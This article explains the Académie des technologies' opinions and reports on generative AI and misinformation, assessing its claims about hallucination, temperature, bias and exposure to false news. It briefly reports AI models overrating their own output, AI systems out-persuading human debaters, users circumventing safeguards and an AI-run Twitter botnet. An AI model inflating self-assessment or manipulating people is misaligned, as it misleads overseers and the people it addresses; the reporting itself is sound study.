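# The Académie des technologies on generative AI and large language models

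## The academy and its publications on generative AI

The Académie des technologies is the French national academy for technology. It was founded in 2000 and became a public establishment in 2007. It is supervised by the ministry of higher education and research and is under the protection of the president of the Republic. At the end of 2025 it had 389 members. Its missions are to make proposals and recommendations, explain emerging technologies and strategic choices to decision-makers and the public, and draw young people and women into technical careers. It cannot make rules, license products or fine companies, so its texts on artificial intelligence (AI) have practical effect only when ministers, regulators, teachers or firms act on them.

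The academy began publishing on generative AI in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The academy often calls an LLM a *langageur*, a French coinage. Its focus has since moved from the models to the false information they may help produce, and in 2026 to all false or manipulative information, whether or not AI is involved.

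### The members

According to the April 2026 brochure of the Académie des technologies (2026), sitting members choose new ones each year, aiming for a balance of women and men, of expertise and of careers. Each newcomer has a sponsor inside the academy. A state subsidy pays for most of the academy's work, and two public research bodies, the CNRS and the CEA, lend it staff.

Some members of the academy work for AI developers. The Académie des technologies' *Rapport d'activité 2025* lists the 18 people elected that year, including Joëlle Barral, who directs AI research at Google DeepMind, and Patrick Pérez, chief executive of the French AI laboratory Kyutai. David Chavalarias, a CNRS researcher who studies the social effects of algorithms, and Winston Maxwell, a specialist in digital regulation at the engineering school Télécom Paris, were also elected. The *Rapport d'activité 2024* lists that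 year's new members, including Isabelle Guyon, a research director at Google DeepMind; Jean-Philippe Vert of the health-AI company Owkin; and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure and works on AI strategy and regulation.

The academy's members also include former regulators and policymakers. Thierry Breton was the EU commissioner for the internal market when the EU adopted the two laws that the academy discusses most, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the AI Act, published in July 2024. The DSA makes large online platforms assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and the AI Act regulates artificial intelligence. Nicolas Curien, an economist and founding member of the academy, led its work on misinformation. He used to sit on the board of the broadcasting regulator that has since become Arcom, which now also covers online communication.

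Barral and Pérez joined after the academy adopted its 2024 report on generative AI and before it adopted the follow-up in 2026. The follow-up, *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l’ère numérique* (the fight against toxic information in the digital age; Weil, Curien and colleagues, 2026), lists the working group's members and its possible conflicts of interest.

### What each kind of text commits the academy to

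The academy publishes its positions as opinions (*avis*) and reports (*rapports*). Members can start the work themselves, or a public authority can request it. A standing thematic group or an ad hoc one then drafts the text. One committee helps to organise the work and another examines its method. Finally, the plenary assembly, made up of all the members, votes on the text.

According to its title page, the general assembly voted on and approved *IA générative & mésinformation* (Curien, Biernat and colleagues, December 2024), the main text on generative AI. The evidence for opinions is less direct. Under the rule in the Académie des technologies' brochure, the assembly deliberates and votes on publications, including opinions. The 2023 opinion on language models therefore very probably went through the same procedure, although the brochure describes the rules as they stood three years later.

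A vote does not mean that the members agreed on everything. Weil and colleagues write that they deliberately left some debates unsettled, including the trade-off between broad freedom of expression and guaranteed access to reliable information. Several reviewers wanted parts of the 2026 report to go deeper, but the group preferred to publish sooner.

Transcripts of the academy's thematic sessions carry much less weight. The relevant one, *IA générative et mésinformation* (Curien, 2024), is easy to confuse with the report that followed, which has almost the same title. The academy states on the first page that the remarks are not its position, that each speaker has approved the transcription of their own contribution, and that people who asked questions remain anonymous. Speakers can therefore talk more loosely. At the session, for example, the computer scientist Michèle Sebag repeated a fellow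 member's view that the step from "ChatGPT 3" to "ChatGPT 4" was like the step from monkey to man. This was one member's impression, reported second-hand, and was not put to a vote.

What members publish elsewhere represents only their own views, whatever title they sign with, but official texts can draw on it. The 2024 report's analysis opens with a part on why false information spreads online, which develops an article Curien published in a web magazine in 2020. Curien's argument became the academy's when the assembly adopted the report.

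The status of the annexes to the 2026 report is less clear. The assembly adopted the volume that contains them, but the working group treats several of their subjects as unfinished. The annexes include a case study, signed by Pierre Feillet, of a discredited 2012 paper on genetically modified maize, and an outline of a voluntary system for certifying who wrote a text and how much of it a machine generated.

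### The texts from 2023 to 2026

In order of date, the main texts and events are these:

- **April 2023:** the opinion *Prouesses et limites de l'imitation artificielle de langages* (feats and limits of the artificial imitation of languages).
- **July 2023 to September 2024:** monthly meetings of the working group on generative AI and misinformation.
- **10 July 2024:** the thematic session at which the group presented its analysis.
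- **December 2024:** the report *IA générative & mésinformation*.
- **February 2025:** the report's public launch.
- **12 June 2026:** a press statement on AI and "toxic information".
- **June 2026:** the report *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l'ère numérique*, which the assembly had adopted on 13 May.

The 2023 opinion dealt with conversational agents, "including ChatGPT" according to its subtitle. The Académie des technologies lists it in its activity report for that year, along with a separate text on trust in AI as a selling point. Curien and colleagues later described the opinion as essentially technical, operational and industrial, with only marginal attention to how the models might affect the quality of public information. They noted that a 2022 report by a commission under the sociologist Gérald Bronner had covered misinformation in the digital age without concentrating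 on generative AI. They intended their own report to address generative AI and the quality of public information together.

About thirty people from inside and outside the academy took part. They met by videoconference and heard about fifteen experts: researchers in computer science and the social sciences, digital entrepreneurs, journalists, officials and politicians. Curien directed the writing. The other named contributors were Sebag, Maxwell (not yet a member), the data scientist Éric Biernat, the economist Joëlle Toledano, Chantal Jouanno and Étienne Klein. The resulting publication covers how language models work, research on the effects of false information, detection tools, financial markets and the law. It also discusses Viginum, the French state service created in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference.

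By the July 2024 session, the group had met about a dozen times. It presented only its analysis because the recommendations were unfinished. The summary of Curien's session corresponds almost paragraph for paragraph to the executive summary that the assembly adopted later that year, so the main findings were in place by the summer.

Members of the academy did most of the checking. Curien and colleagues thank three of them as principal reviewers: Bronner, the computer scientist Albert Benveniste, and Klein. Klein also contributed to the report, and Bronner had led the earlier inquiry that the report sets out to complement. Other members sent comments as well. Internal review is a reasonable way to catch errors and find out whether the assembly will accept a text, but it is not the same as review by specialists with no connection to the authors. The hearings bring in outside knowledge, but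 the group decides how to use it.

The academy launched the report on 5 February 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris, with a press release, the Académie des technologies' *Lutte contre la mésinformation à l’ère de l’IA* (2025). A public webinar followed on 14 February. The Académie des technologies counts 20 publications for 2025: eight texts on subjects from quantum computers to persistent chemical pollutants, and a series of twelve opinions on the industries that France will need between 2035 and 2050. None of them deals with generative AI as such, though those on education technology and digital twins (virtual replicas of physical objects or processes) touch on AI. Members continued to discuss the subject in sessions. In a 2025 session, whose transcript the academy posted in March 2026, Bouverot, David and Gallois (2026) covered AI, French competitiveness and geopolitics,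 again as individual speakers.

Curien and colleagues had envisaged regular updates to the 2024 report because the field changes so quickly. Instead, a new report with a wider subject appeared eighteen months later. It was released on Monday 15 June 2026 and is 190 pages long, according to *Infox et réseaux sociaux* (2026), an article in the French technology publication Clubic. Thierry Weil and Curien directed the report, and the contributors included Maxwell, Sebag and the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron. The assembly discussed a draft on 8 April 2026 and voted on the corrected text five weeks later. Weil and colleagues call the new report and, in retrospect, the 2024 one interim reports, and say that the group is continuing its work.

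It updates the 2024 report only in part. It repeats some of the recommendations and gives the legal analysis its own chapter. However, generative AI is now sixth on a list of eight recent changes that make manipulation more dangerous, after others such as state spending on influence and the reach of social networks. No chapter revisits how language models work, so the academy's adopted position on that question still dates from 2023 and 2024, several generations of models ago.

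Three days before the release, the Académie des technologies (2026) responded in a press statement to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. On 4 June Anthropic had argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily suspend the development of the most advanced AI if the risks became too high. The academy answered that the main issue is keeping control over how information spreads in the digital world, not slowing or stopping AI. In its view, AI accelerated and amplified the problem but did not create it. The academy did not say whether the ability to pause would be feasible or useful. The statement is based on the report, which was then in press, and does not mention a separate vote on the statement itself.

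### Misinformation, disinformation and toxic information

The academy changed its basic vocabulary between the two reports. In 2024, Curien and colleagues nested the terms, each inside the one before. In 2026, Weil and colleagues adopted a scheme from the Council of Europe, which the World Health Organization also uses. It classifies information by whether it is true and, separately, by whether someone is using it to manipulate people.

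| Term | 2024 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Malinformation | All defective information, including information that is not strictly inaccurate but is incomplete, truncated or partisan | True information, possibly incomplete or biased, that someone spreads in order to manipulate |
| Misinformation | False information, whether by mistake or on purpose | False information that someone spreads without intent to harm |
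| Disinformation, or *infox* | False information that someone has falsified in order to manipulate | False information that someone spreads in order to manipulate |
| Deepfake | Disinformation made with AI | Disinformation made with AI |

The top two rows change between 2024 and 2026, while the bottom two hardly do. A forged document counted as misinformation in 2024 but no longer does. An accurate but one-sided article whose author sincerely believes it counted as malinformation in 2024, but the 2026 scheme has no term for it because it is neither false nor manipulative. The 2026 report is not quite consistent, since its section on method defines malinformation as misleading, partial or partisan information, with no mention of intent.

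The 2024 definitions also create a problem in describing hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. A model that invents a date does not intend to deceive anyone, so under the academy's definitions the result is misinformation, not disinformation. Yet in their executive summary, Curien and colleagues call generative AI a potential pocket of *disinformation*, by construction and regardless of its designers' intentions. The corresponding heading in the body of the report uses *misinformation*, which fits the definitions better.

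By 2026 the group had decided that the effects of information mattered more than its category. Weil and colleagues define toxic information as any information that reduces people's ability to understand their surroundings and to act in their own interest or the general interest, whether or not anyone intends harm. The English summary of their report translates this term as "fake news", which the academy had used in 2024 as a synonym for deliberate disinformation only. Readers who rely on the English text will therefore take several statements about all toxic information, including honest errors, to be about deliberate lies.

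## What the academy concludes from how language models work

Curien and colleagues claim that generative AI is a potential source of false information "by construction". They infer this from how an LLM produces text and do not measure how often models are wrong. The claim is therefore only as reliable as their account of how LLMs work, which contains some mistakes.

### The 2023 opinion and one member's view

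The academy wrote its 2023 opinion because of the worldwide public reaction to ChatGPT, according to Curien and colleagues. In it, the academy weighed the benefits and drawbacks of LLMs and stressed how quickly the field was changing.

One member, Yves Caseau, went into more detail on his blog that May. *Adding Language Fluency and Knowledge Compression to the AI Toolbox* (2023) gives his personal view, based on his work at Michelin, and does not commit the academy. It adds LLMs, as one tool among several, to a map of AI techniques from the academy's 2017 report on AI. The map sorts techniques by whether the problem is precise or open and whether there is plenty of labelled data. LLMs bring fluency in language and a large store of compressed knowledge, which Caseau prefers to call "artificial knowledge" rather than intelligence. He would choose other tools for planning, scheduling or simulation.

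He therefore expected the most useful systems to be hybrids. Ordinary software can call an LLM to hold a conversation, and an LLM can call outside software, such as the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha, for tasks it does badly. In a factory, auditable components can supervise the opaque ones. The user has to remain in control and be able to check whether an answer is valid and relevant.

Caseau also rejected the idea that an LLM is only a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning. His main evidence was that new behaviour seemed to emerge once models passed about 5 billion and then 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). He took this claim from Thomas Wolf, a leader of the BLOOM model team, whom the academy had interviewed. The thresholds are weak evidence, since Caseau also noted that Meta's smaller LLaMA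 model could beat the larger GPT-3. But he was right that the training task alone doesn't show what a model can do, and the 2024 report relies heavily on that task.

### Three levels of training

Curien and colleagues divide an LLM into three levels. The model learns to form sentences at the first level, to answer the user's question with them at the second, and what to say and, above all, what not to say at the third.

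The first level is next-word prediction. Given "the cat ate", the model assigns probabilities to "the mouse", "the fish", "the bird" and so on. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is called autoregression. Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which are often fragments of words. This level requires data from the web and private sources, thousands of graphics processors, months of computing and millions of dollars.

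The academy also uses the cat and mouse story to explain hallucination. As the story gets longer, the database contains fewer and fewer relevant examples, because few texts feature a mouse that ran through the grass and then fell on the cat. The probabilities become less informative, and the model starts to make things up.

Training condenses texts into the parameters of a neural network, and an LLM does not look those texts up as it writes. Unlike a program that counts phrases in an archive, it can assign sensible probabilities to sentences that nobody has ever written. The next word does not become harder to predict as a text gets longer. Two hundred pages into a detective story, for example, there are fewer plausible names for the murderer than on page one. It matters more whether the model has learned the particular fact that a sentence needs. A model can keep a long invented story consistent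 and still get a minor scientist's date of birth wrong in the first line of a text.

Their account of attention, the mechanism that lets a model take context into account, also confuses two kinds of weights. They write that attention calculates the weights of the network's neurons, but those weights are parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion), which are set in training and stay the same from one request to the next. The model calculates attention weights afresh for each text, and they determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. In "the cat ate the mouse because it was hungry", they allow the model to draw on "cat" when it processes "it".

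At the second level, developers train the model on examples of questions and answers. The user's prompt then sets the language, length and style. At the third level, human annotators judge which answers are acceptable, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce more of them. Curien and colleagues describe the result as a system of values aligned with the morals of the company. They contrast it with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users easily pushed into racist statements in 2016. Users can sometimes circumvent the safeguards added at the third level.

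The academy discusses this third level of training almost entirely in terms of morals and offensive content, but the same training can also reward a model for accuracy or for admitting that it does not know.

### Temperature

LLMs have a setting called temperature, which Curien and colleagues describe as a probability floor below which the model excludes words. On their account, a low floor means a high temperature and an inventive model that may hallucinate, while a high floor means a conservative model that may go round in circles.

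They have the direction of the effect right and the mechanism wrong. The network gives each possible next word *i* a score *z_i*, and the temperature *T* rescales the scores before the program turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Suppose that "mouse", "fish" and "bird" have scores of 3, 2 and 0. The table gives their probabilities at three temperatures and with a real floor of 10%.

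| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1 with a 10% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| fish | 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| bird | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0 |

Raising the temperature makes "bird" three times as likely, while the floor removes it. Developers do use such floors, but as a setting separate from temperature. Temperature never removes a word or changes the order of the candidates.

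A lower temperature makes a model's answers more uniform, but it does not stop the model from hallucinating. At the lowest setting, the model always picks the top-scoring word, so if that word is part of a falsehood, the model will produce the same falsehood every time.

The report's cat example also leaves out chance, because the model in it simply selects the most probable word. Flandrin (2023), a physicist and former president of the separate Académie des sciences, had explained more precisely in *L'Humanité Magazine* that ChatGPT chooses its answer partly at random from the most probable ones.

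### Hallucination "by construction"

The argument itself is short. Training makes an LLM produce plausible text, plausible text is sometimes false, and so the model will sometimes produce falsehoods that nobody intended. Curien and colleagues have a good example from image captioning. A system described a photograph as customers crowding around fruit stalls in a tropical market. The people were sellers and the goods were vegetables. (They attribute the caption to DALL-E, which generates images from text, not the reverse.)

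This is correct as a statement about what can happen, which is all that "potential source" means. Flandrin and Caseau also both used the phrase "by construction" in 2023. Caseau's version is the most precise because he limits it to cases where the training texts lack the relevant knowledge. When he asked GPT about laws and standards, it answered common questions well but then invented subsections of real documents. When he asked for his own biography, it mixed real jobs with books he had not written and posts he could plausibly have held but never did.

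In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues stated this narrower version mathematically. They considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After the first level of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This supports the academy's claim for models trained only to predict the next word.

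But Kalai and colleagues argue that finished systems don't have to hallucinate, because they can decline to answer. They attribute much of the problem to tests that award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under those rules, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each error. If a model is right with probability *p*, its average score for answering is then *p* − (1−*p*)·*t*/(1−*t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing.

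OpenAI published figures alongside that work that are hard to explain by architecture alone. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered correctly 24% of the time and wrongly 75% of the time, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time, and declined to answer the rest. Both models generate text token by token and were right about equally often, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

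In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun put forward a stronger architectural argument than the academy's. If each token has an independent chance *e* of sending the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1−*e*)^*n*. With a one-in-a-thousand risk per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. The argument's weak points are its assumptions that the risk is independent for each token and that the answer can't recover from an error. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer, can correct an early mistake later in the same text.

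Reasoning does not give a model facts it lacks. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 reasoning model hallucinated 33% of the time on a test of questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1.

Retrieval, in which the system first fetches documents and bases its answer on them, addresses the gap more directly. Curien and colleagues present it mainly as a way to add recent information or a company's own documents. It also reduces guessing, but the system can still fetch the wrong document or misread the right one. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval and found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those tools date from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date, but someone still has to check the sources.

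The tendency to fill gaps comes from the first level of training, but how often a gap turns into a false statement depends on later training, retrieval and the tests that developers choose to optimise for. The academy therefore understates the designers' responsibility with its phrase "independently of the intentions of its designers".

### Bias and the editorial line

Curien and colleagues trace bias to the first and third levels, which are the texts that developers train the model on and their decisions about which answers are acceptable. Their example uses first names that suggest social class in France. A model continues "Kevin came out of" with "prison", and "Jean-Benoît came out of" with "the house". They do not say which model did this. They also state that many consumer LLMs showed asymmetries of race, gender and religion in spring 2024, citing a 2016 work by Tolga Bolukbasi on word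 embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. This citation cannot establish their statement, although the statement is very likely true.

This leads the academy to compare an LLM's leanings to a newspaper's editorial line. It considers such leanings natural, but a newspaper's are generally explicit and a model's are not. As evidence of political leanings, it reports that some Republican users judged the first LLMs to be Democratic or even "woke", a judgment that reflects those users as much as the models. Establishing a model's leanings would take systematic testing, which the academy wants its proposed observatory to do.

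The comparison with newspapers is useful but limited, because every reader of a newspaper gets the same article, while an LLM's answer varies with the wording of the question, the language, the operator's instructions and chance. An LLM's editorial line is a tendency across many answers, so a few striking examples are a poor way to measure it.

Fine-tuning, which retrains a model on a much smaller set of chosen documents, costs far less than the original training. Curien and colleagues warn that it offers no guarantee, and that correction ultimately depends on human evaluators whose instructions are extremely hard to write. I expect this to remain true however good the models get, because deciding which answer to a contested question is acceptable is an editorial choice.

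### The Turing test and fast thinking

A machine passes the Turing test if an observer cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. Curien and colleagues say that AI has passed the test in games, image recognition and now language, but they see two problems with relying on it. The first is that conversation does not prove understanding, which they illustrate with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". In their version, a person in a closed room uses a machine to answer messages in Chinese, and an observer outside wrongly concludes that the person speaks the language. The second is that a statement can be convincing but false, as belief in a flat Earth shows.

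For a report on misinformation, only the point about falsehood matters much, because whether the Chinese room "understands" Chinese doesn't affect whether its answers are correct. The academy also calls the Turing test a necessary condition for human-level AI, which is too strong. A machine could match people at every intellectual task and still fail the test by calculating too fast.

They then compare a basic LLM to "system 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for quick, approximate thinking. "System 2" is slower and checks whether the answers are consistent. On this view, LLMs are weak at mathematics, logic and numerical reasoning, at scientific reasoning (including in history and sociology), and at anything that requires common sense or an understanding of causes. Their remedy is to attach a specialised engine such as Mathematica, much as Caseau had suggested.

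As evidence that language models are weak in mathematics and logic, the academy cites a 2023 paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. The paper shows only that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer when asked who or what B is. This is a surprising failure of recall, but it is little evidence about mathematical ability.

Curien and colleagues were also writing just as language models were changing. In the adopted report, they included the comparison with the step from monkey to man, which Sebag had repeated at the July 2024 session, and extended it to the step from GPT-4 to o1. They attributed such progress to the millions of users whose questions exposed errors. But o1's main novelty was that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. It does some of the work of system 2 while still predicting one token at a time, and they did not revise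 the Kahneman passage to account for this.

About three years after ChatGPT's release, France's parliamentary office for science and technology held a hearing on reasoning models and on "world models", which learn how an environment behaves and may surpass or replace LLMs. According to the record published by the Assemblée nationale, some developments had come sooner than the office had imagined.

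### Mathematics and everyday work in 2026

The claim about mathematics no longer holds. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), Terence Tao discusses two heavily AI-assisted proofs about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, with no outside force acting on the fluid. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations. A computer can check versions of both proofs line by line.

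That check partly vindicates the hybrid approach that Caseau and the 2024 report favoured. A program that accepts only valid steps does what Kahneman's system 2 is supposed to do, and more strictly than any person. But the models have also become far better at reasoning, which the report treated as a weakness of the technology.

The academy's caution has held up better where no such check exists. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index.

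The models' shortcomings in research tasks differed from those the academy had listed. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking a model to review its own report is a poor substitute for Caseau's pilot.

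## What the academy takes from published studies of misinformation

False information does harm mainly by changing what people believe or do. Knowing how a language model works doesn't show how often that happens, so the academy's 2024 report draws on published research about readers, viewers and voters. Curien and colleagues describe a first wave of studies that raised alarm and a second, more sceptical wave. They answer three arguments from the second wave, about relevance, method and volume, but conclude that researchers still know little about how exposure to disinformation changes behaviour, and that it is too early to tell whether generative AI will make the problem much worse.

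They also warn against "misinfo-scepticism", which they liken to climate scepticism. The comparison is unfair because climate sceptics reject a large body of measurements, whereas the sceptics in this debate include the people who measured misinformation.

### Exposure and changes of mind

The argument about relevance is that most research measures what people believe or feel shortly after they see false information, and rarely what they go on to do. Joëlle Toledano, speaking at Curien's July 2024 session, cited a 2023 review in which 97% of studies covered immediate online reactions, mostly on Twitter. She added that in France, anti-vaccine messages were widespread online during the Covid pandemic, yet a large majority of people got vaccinated. Similarly, Éric Zemmour attracted great attention on Twitter, but the rival Rassemblement national won far more votes. Neither example shows what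 would have happened without the messages, which a study of influence has to estimate.

Even the effect on beliefs is uncertain. The academy's main evidence is an experiment by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They recruited 23,377 American Facebook users and, for half of them, ranked posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower in their feeds. The change lasted from late September to late December 2020 and cut the share of like-minded content from 53.7% to 36.2%. It had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had specified in advance, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

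Curien and colleagues reply that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, and identify three weaknesses in the experiment. It began six weeks before a presidential election, when users were already saturated with political information. The vote took place midway through the experiment, and people rarely reverse a choice they have just made. Lastly, reducing like-minded content may have little effect even if increasing it would push some people towards fanaticism. Nyhan and colleagues accept this last point. They reduced like-minded content for ethical reasons, and they add that three months is too short to show the effect of years on the platform.

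The experiment is also a less direct test of misinformation than the academy's discussion suggests. Most like-minded content is not false, and most of it is not political. Posts from sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly spreading misinformation made up only 0.76% of what the control group saw and 0.55% of what the treated group saw. The result is good evidence against a simple account of echo chambers, but it provides little evidence of what a large increase in fake content would do.

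### Surveys and laboratory experiments

The argument about method is that the findings on belief are fragile, because researchers rely on questionnaires or on laboratory experiments that simplify real life, and usually define fake news as whatever fact-checkers have flagged. Curien and colleagues answer that these problems affect the whole field, including the sceptics' work, and that researchers should therefore collect data and run experiments carefully.

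People's answers to questionnaires can differ from what they actually do online. Cordonier and Brest (2021), in *Comment les Français s'informent-ils sur Internet ?*, recorded what 2,372 French adults did on their computers, phones and tablets for 30 days in autumn 2020, and asked them about it. About 39% said they had read the newspaper *20 Minutes* online during the month, but the recordings showed that only 28% had.

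Flawed experiments may also understate the danger. *The news we use*, a 2026 review of the news items that psychologists show to participants, found that 35.8% of studies used equal numbers of real and fake stories. In ordinary life, fake stories are much rarer. The review cites an experiment in which people were worse at recognising whichever kind of news was rarer, so a test in which half the stories are fake may overstate how well people spot fakes outside the laboratory.

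### How much false information people see

The argument about volume is that exposure to disinformation is too small to deserve so much worry. Curien and colleagues put this exposure at ten minutes a day in the United States, or 0.15% of online media time, and at five minutes a day in France, or 0.16% of connection time. The academy made a mistake here, because the two French figures cannot both be right. Five minutes would be 0.16% of connection time only if people spent more than 3,000 minutes a day online, and a day has 1,440.

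In France, Cordonier and Brest found that people spent an average of 4.9 minutes a day on online news sources, reliable or not, which was 3% of their time online. Sources classed as unreliable took up 5% of those 4.9 minutes, or about 15 seconds.

The American figures come from Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*. They combined national panels for television, desktop and mobile use from 2016 to 2018. Americans spent 460 minutes a day on these media, including 9.7 minutes on online news. Fake news took up 0.15% of the 460 minutes, or about 40 seconds.

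| Average per person per day | United States, 2016–2018 | France, autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Time online | 227 minutes | roughly 160 minutes |
| All online news | 9.7 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Fake or unreliable online news | about 40 seconds | about 15 seconds |
| The academy's figure for disinformation | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The academy therefore overstated exposure about fourteenfold for the United States and twentyfold for France. The error is in the main text of its report, while a footnote gives the correct French percentages. Toledano had already given the five-minute figure at Curien's session, and nobody seems to have caught the mistake in the months before the assembly's vote. The report also presents the 4.2% and 3% that it quotes for the two countries as the share of news time that people spend online, when they are the share of online time that people spend on news. The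 share of news time spent online was about 15% in the United States, because people watched 54 minutes of television news a day.

With the correct figures, the sceptical argument is stronger than the one the academy set out to answer. But individuals differ widely from the average. In the French panel, 17% of people looked at no online news, while 39% visited at least one unreliable source and spent 11% of their online news time on such sources. In the United States, about 2% of desktop users read more fake news than mainstream news, and most of them read very little news of any kind.

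Both studies probably miss some exposure too. Cordonier and Brest could not see what people watched inside their social media feeds. Allen and colleagues estimated this from the links people clicked. They also classified whole websites, so a false story in a respectable newspaper counted as real news. The data are also old. Aschieri (2026), in *S'informer*, reports a survey by the regulator Arcom in which 44% of French respondents said they got news from social networks every day. That figure comes from a questionnaire, with the weakness just described, but it covers the social media use that the French tracking study left out.

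### The threshold argument

Curien and colleagues accept that exposure to disinformation is low but argue that effects need not be proportional to causes. In their view, disinformation may be "sub-critical" today but close to a threshold beyond which it would become explosive.

Such thresholds exist in models of how things spread. Let *R* be the average number of other people each sharer leads to share a false story. If *R* is below 1, one initial share produces 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1−*R*) shares in total, which is 2 when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *R* is above 1, sharing can keep growing until no one is left who is willing to pass the story on. Slightly more convincing fakes could therefore spread much further, even though past exposure was tiny.

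This makes the argument possible, but the academy offers no evidence that it is true. It does not specify what has the threshold. Single stories already go viral without the whole system exploding, as the fake picture of the Pope in a Balenciaga coat did. The academy itself points out that spectacular stories travel further than ordinary ones, but that this does not show whether recipients believe them.

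Evidence for a threshold would have to be something like platform data showing *R* for false stories rising year after year towards 1, with the largest cascades growing much faster than the number of fakes. Alternatively, an experiment could expose groups to several doses and find that the response jumps at some point. Nyhan and colleagues tested only one dose, in one direction. Researchers outside the platforms can rarely see the platform data needed. The academy rightly complains about this lack of access and wants a public statistical base to remedy it.

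Somebody would also have to specify the threshold in advance, because an explanation that fits every null result is of little value until it rules something out. The academy suggests that disinformation has little visible effect because exposure is below a threshold. In a footnote on the Facebook experiment, it suggests that cutting like-minded content by a third had no effect because exposure was still far above one. These suggestions concern different kinds of content, so they do not contradict each other, but they show that a threshold can be used to explain a null result whether exposure is above or below it.

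Curien and colleagues could have answered the argument about volume more simply. Allen and colleagues themselves say that the prevalence of fake news cannot show how much influence it has, since it might have an outsized effect per minute of exposure or on particular groups. Curien and colleagues do make a related point that holds up well: online fakes are only part of a larger system. They cite research on the rumour of massive fraud in the 2020 American election, which Donald Trump, Fox News and members of the Republican party drove first and social networks relayed afterwards.

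### What generative AI adds

The academy concludes that AI has not changed the foundations of disinformation, which still depends on falsified content and fake accounts. AI makes the fakes more credible and the campaigns more efficient and better targeted. Curien and colleagues compare this to gravity on the Earth and the Moon: the law is the same, but walking is very different. They leave open whether better fakes would release pent-up demand for disinformation or whether that demand is already saturated. In the first case, they expect people to become wary rather than gullible, but warn that they could end up doubting everything. They acknowledge that the feared disruption of the 2024 elections did not happen.

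The academy cites *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) to show that networks of automated accounts are a real danger. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", which ChatGPT tends to write when it refuses a request. Most of the accounts they checked by hand belonged to people quoting the chatbot, but some kept linking to three suspicious websites. By following those links, they found 1,140 accounts that posted machine-written text beside stolen selfies. These accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency and had an average of 74 followers each, many of them other bots in the network.

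The study proves that such networks exist. It does not measure whether they changed anyone's mind, so it does not support the academy's further claim that dormant bots win people's trust and even empathy. The study found this network only because the network's operators forgot to filter out the refusals, so it does not show how many better-run networks there are.

Much better evidence on persuasion has appeared since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted ratings 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among people who began as opponents,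 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The last experiment measured behaviour, which the academy had found missing from the literature, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a children's charity.

The AI's advantage in these experiments came from quantity, whereas the academy had stressed credibility and targeting. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This should be somewhat reassuring about bots that post short messages on social networks, though the researchers did not test those.

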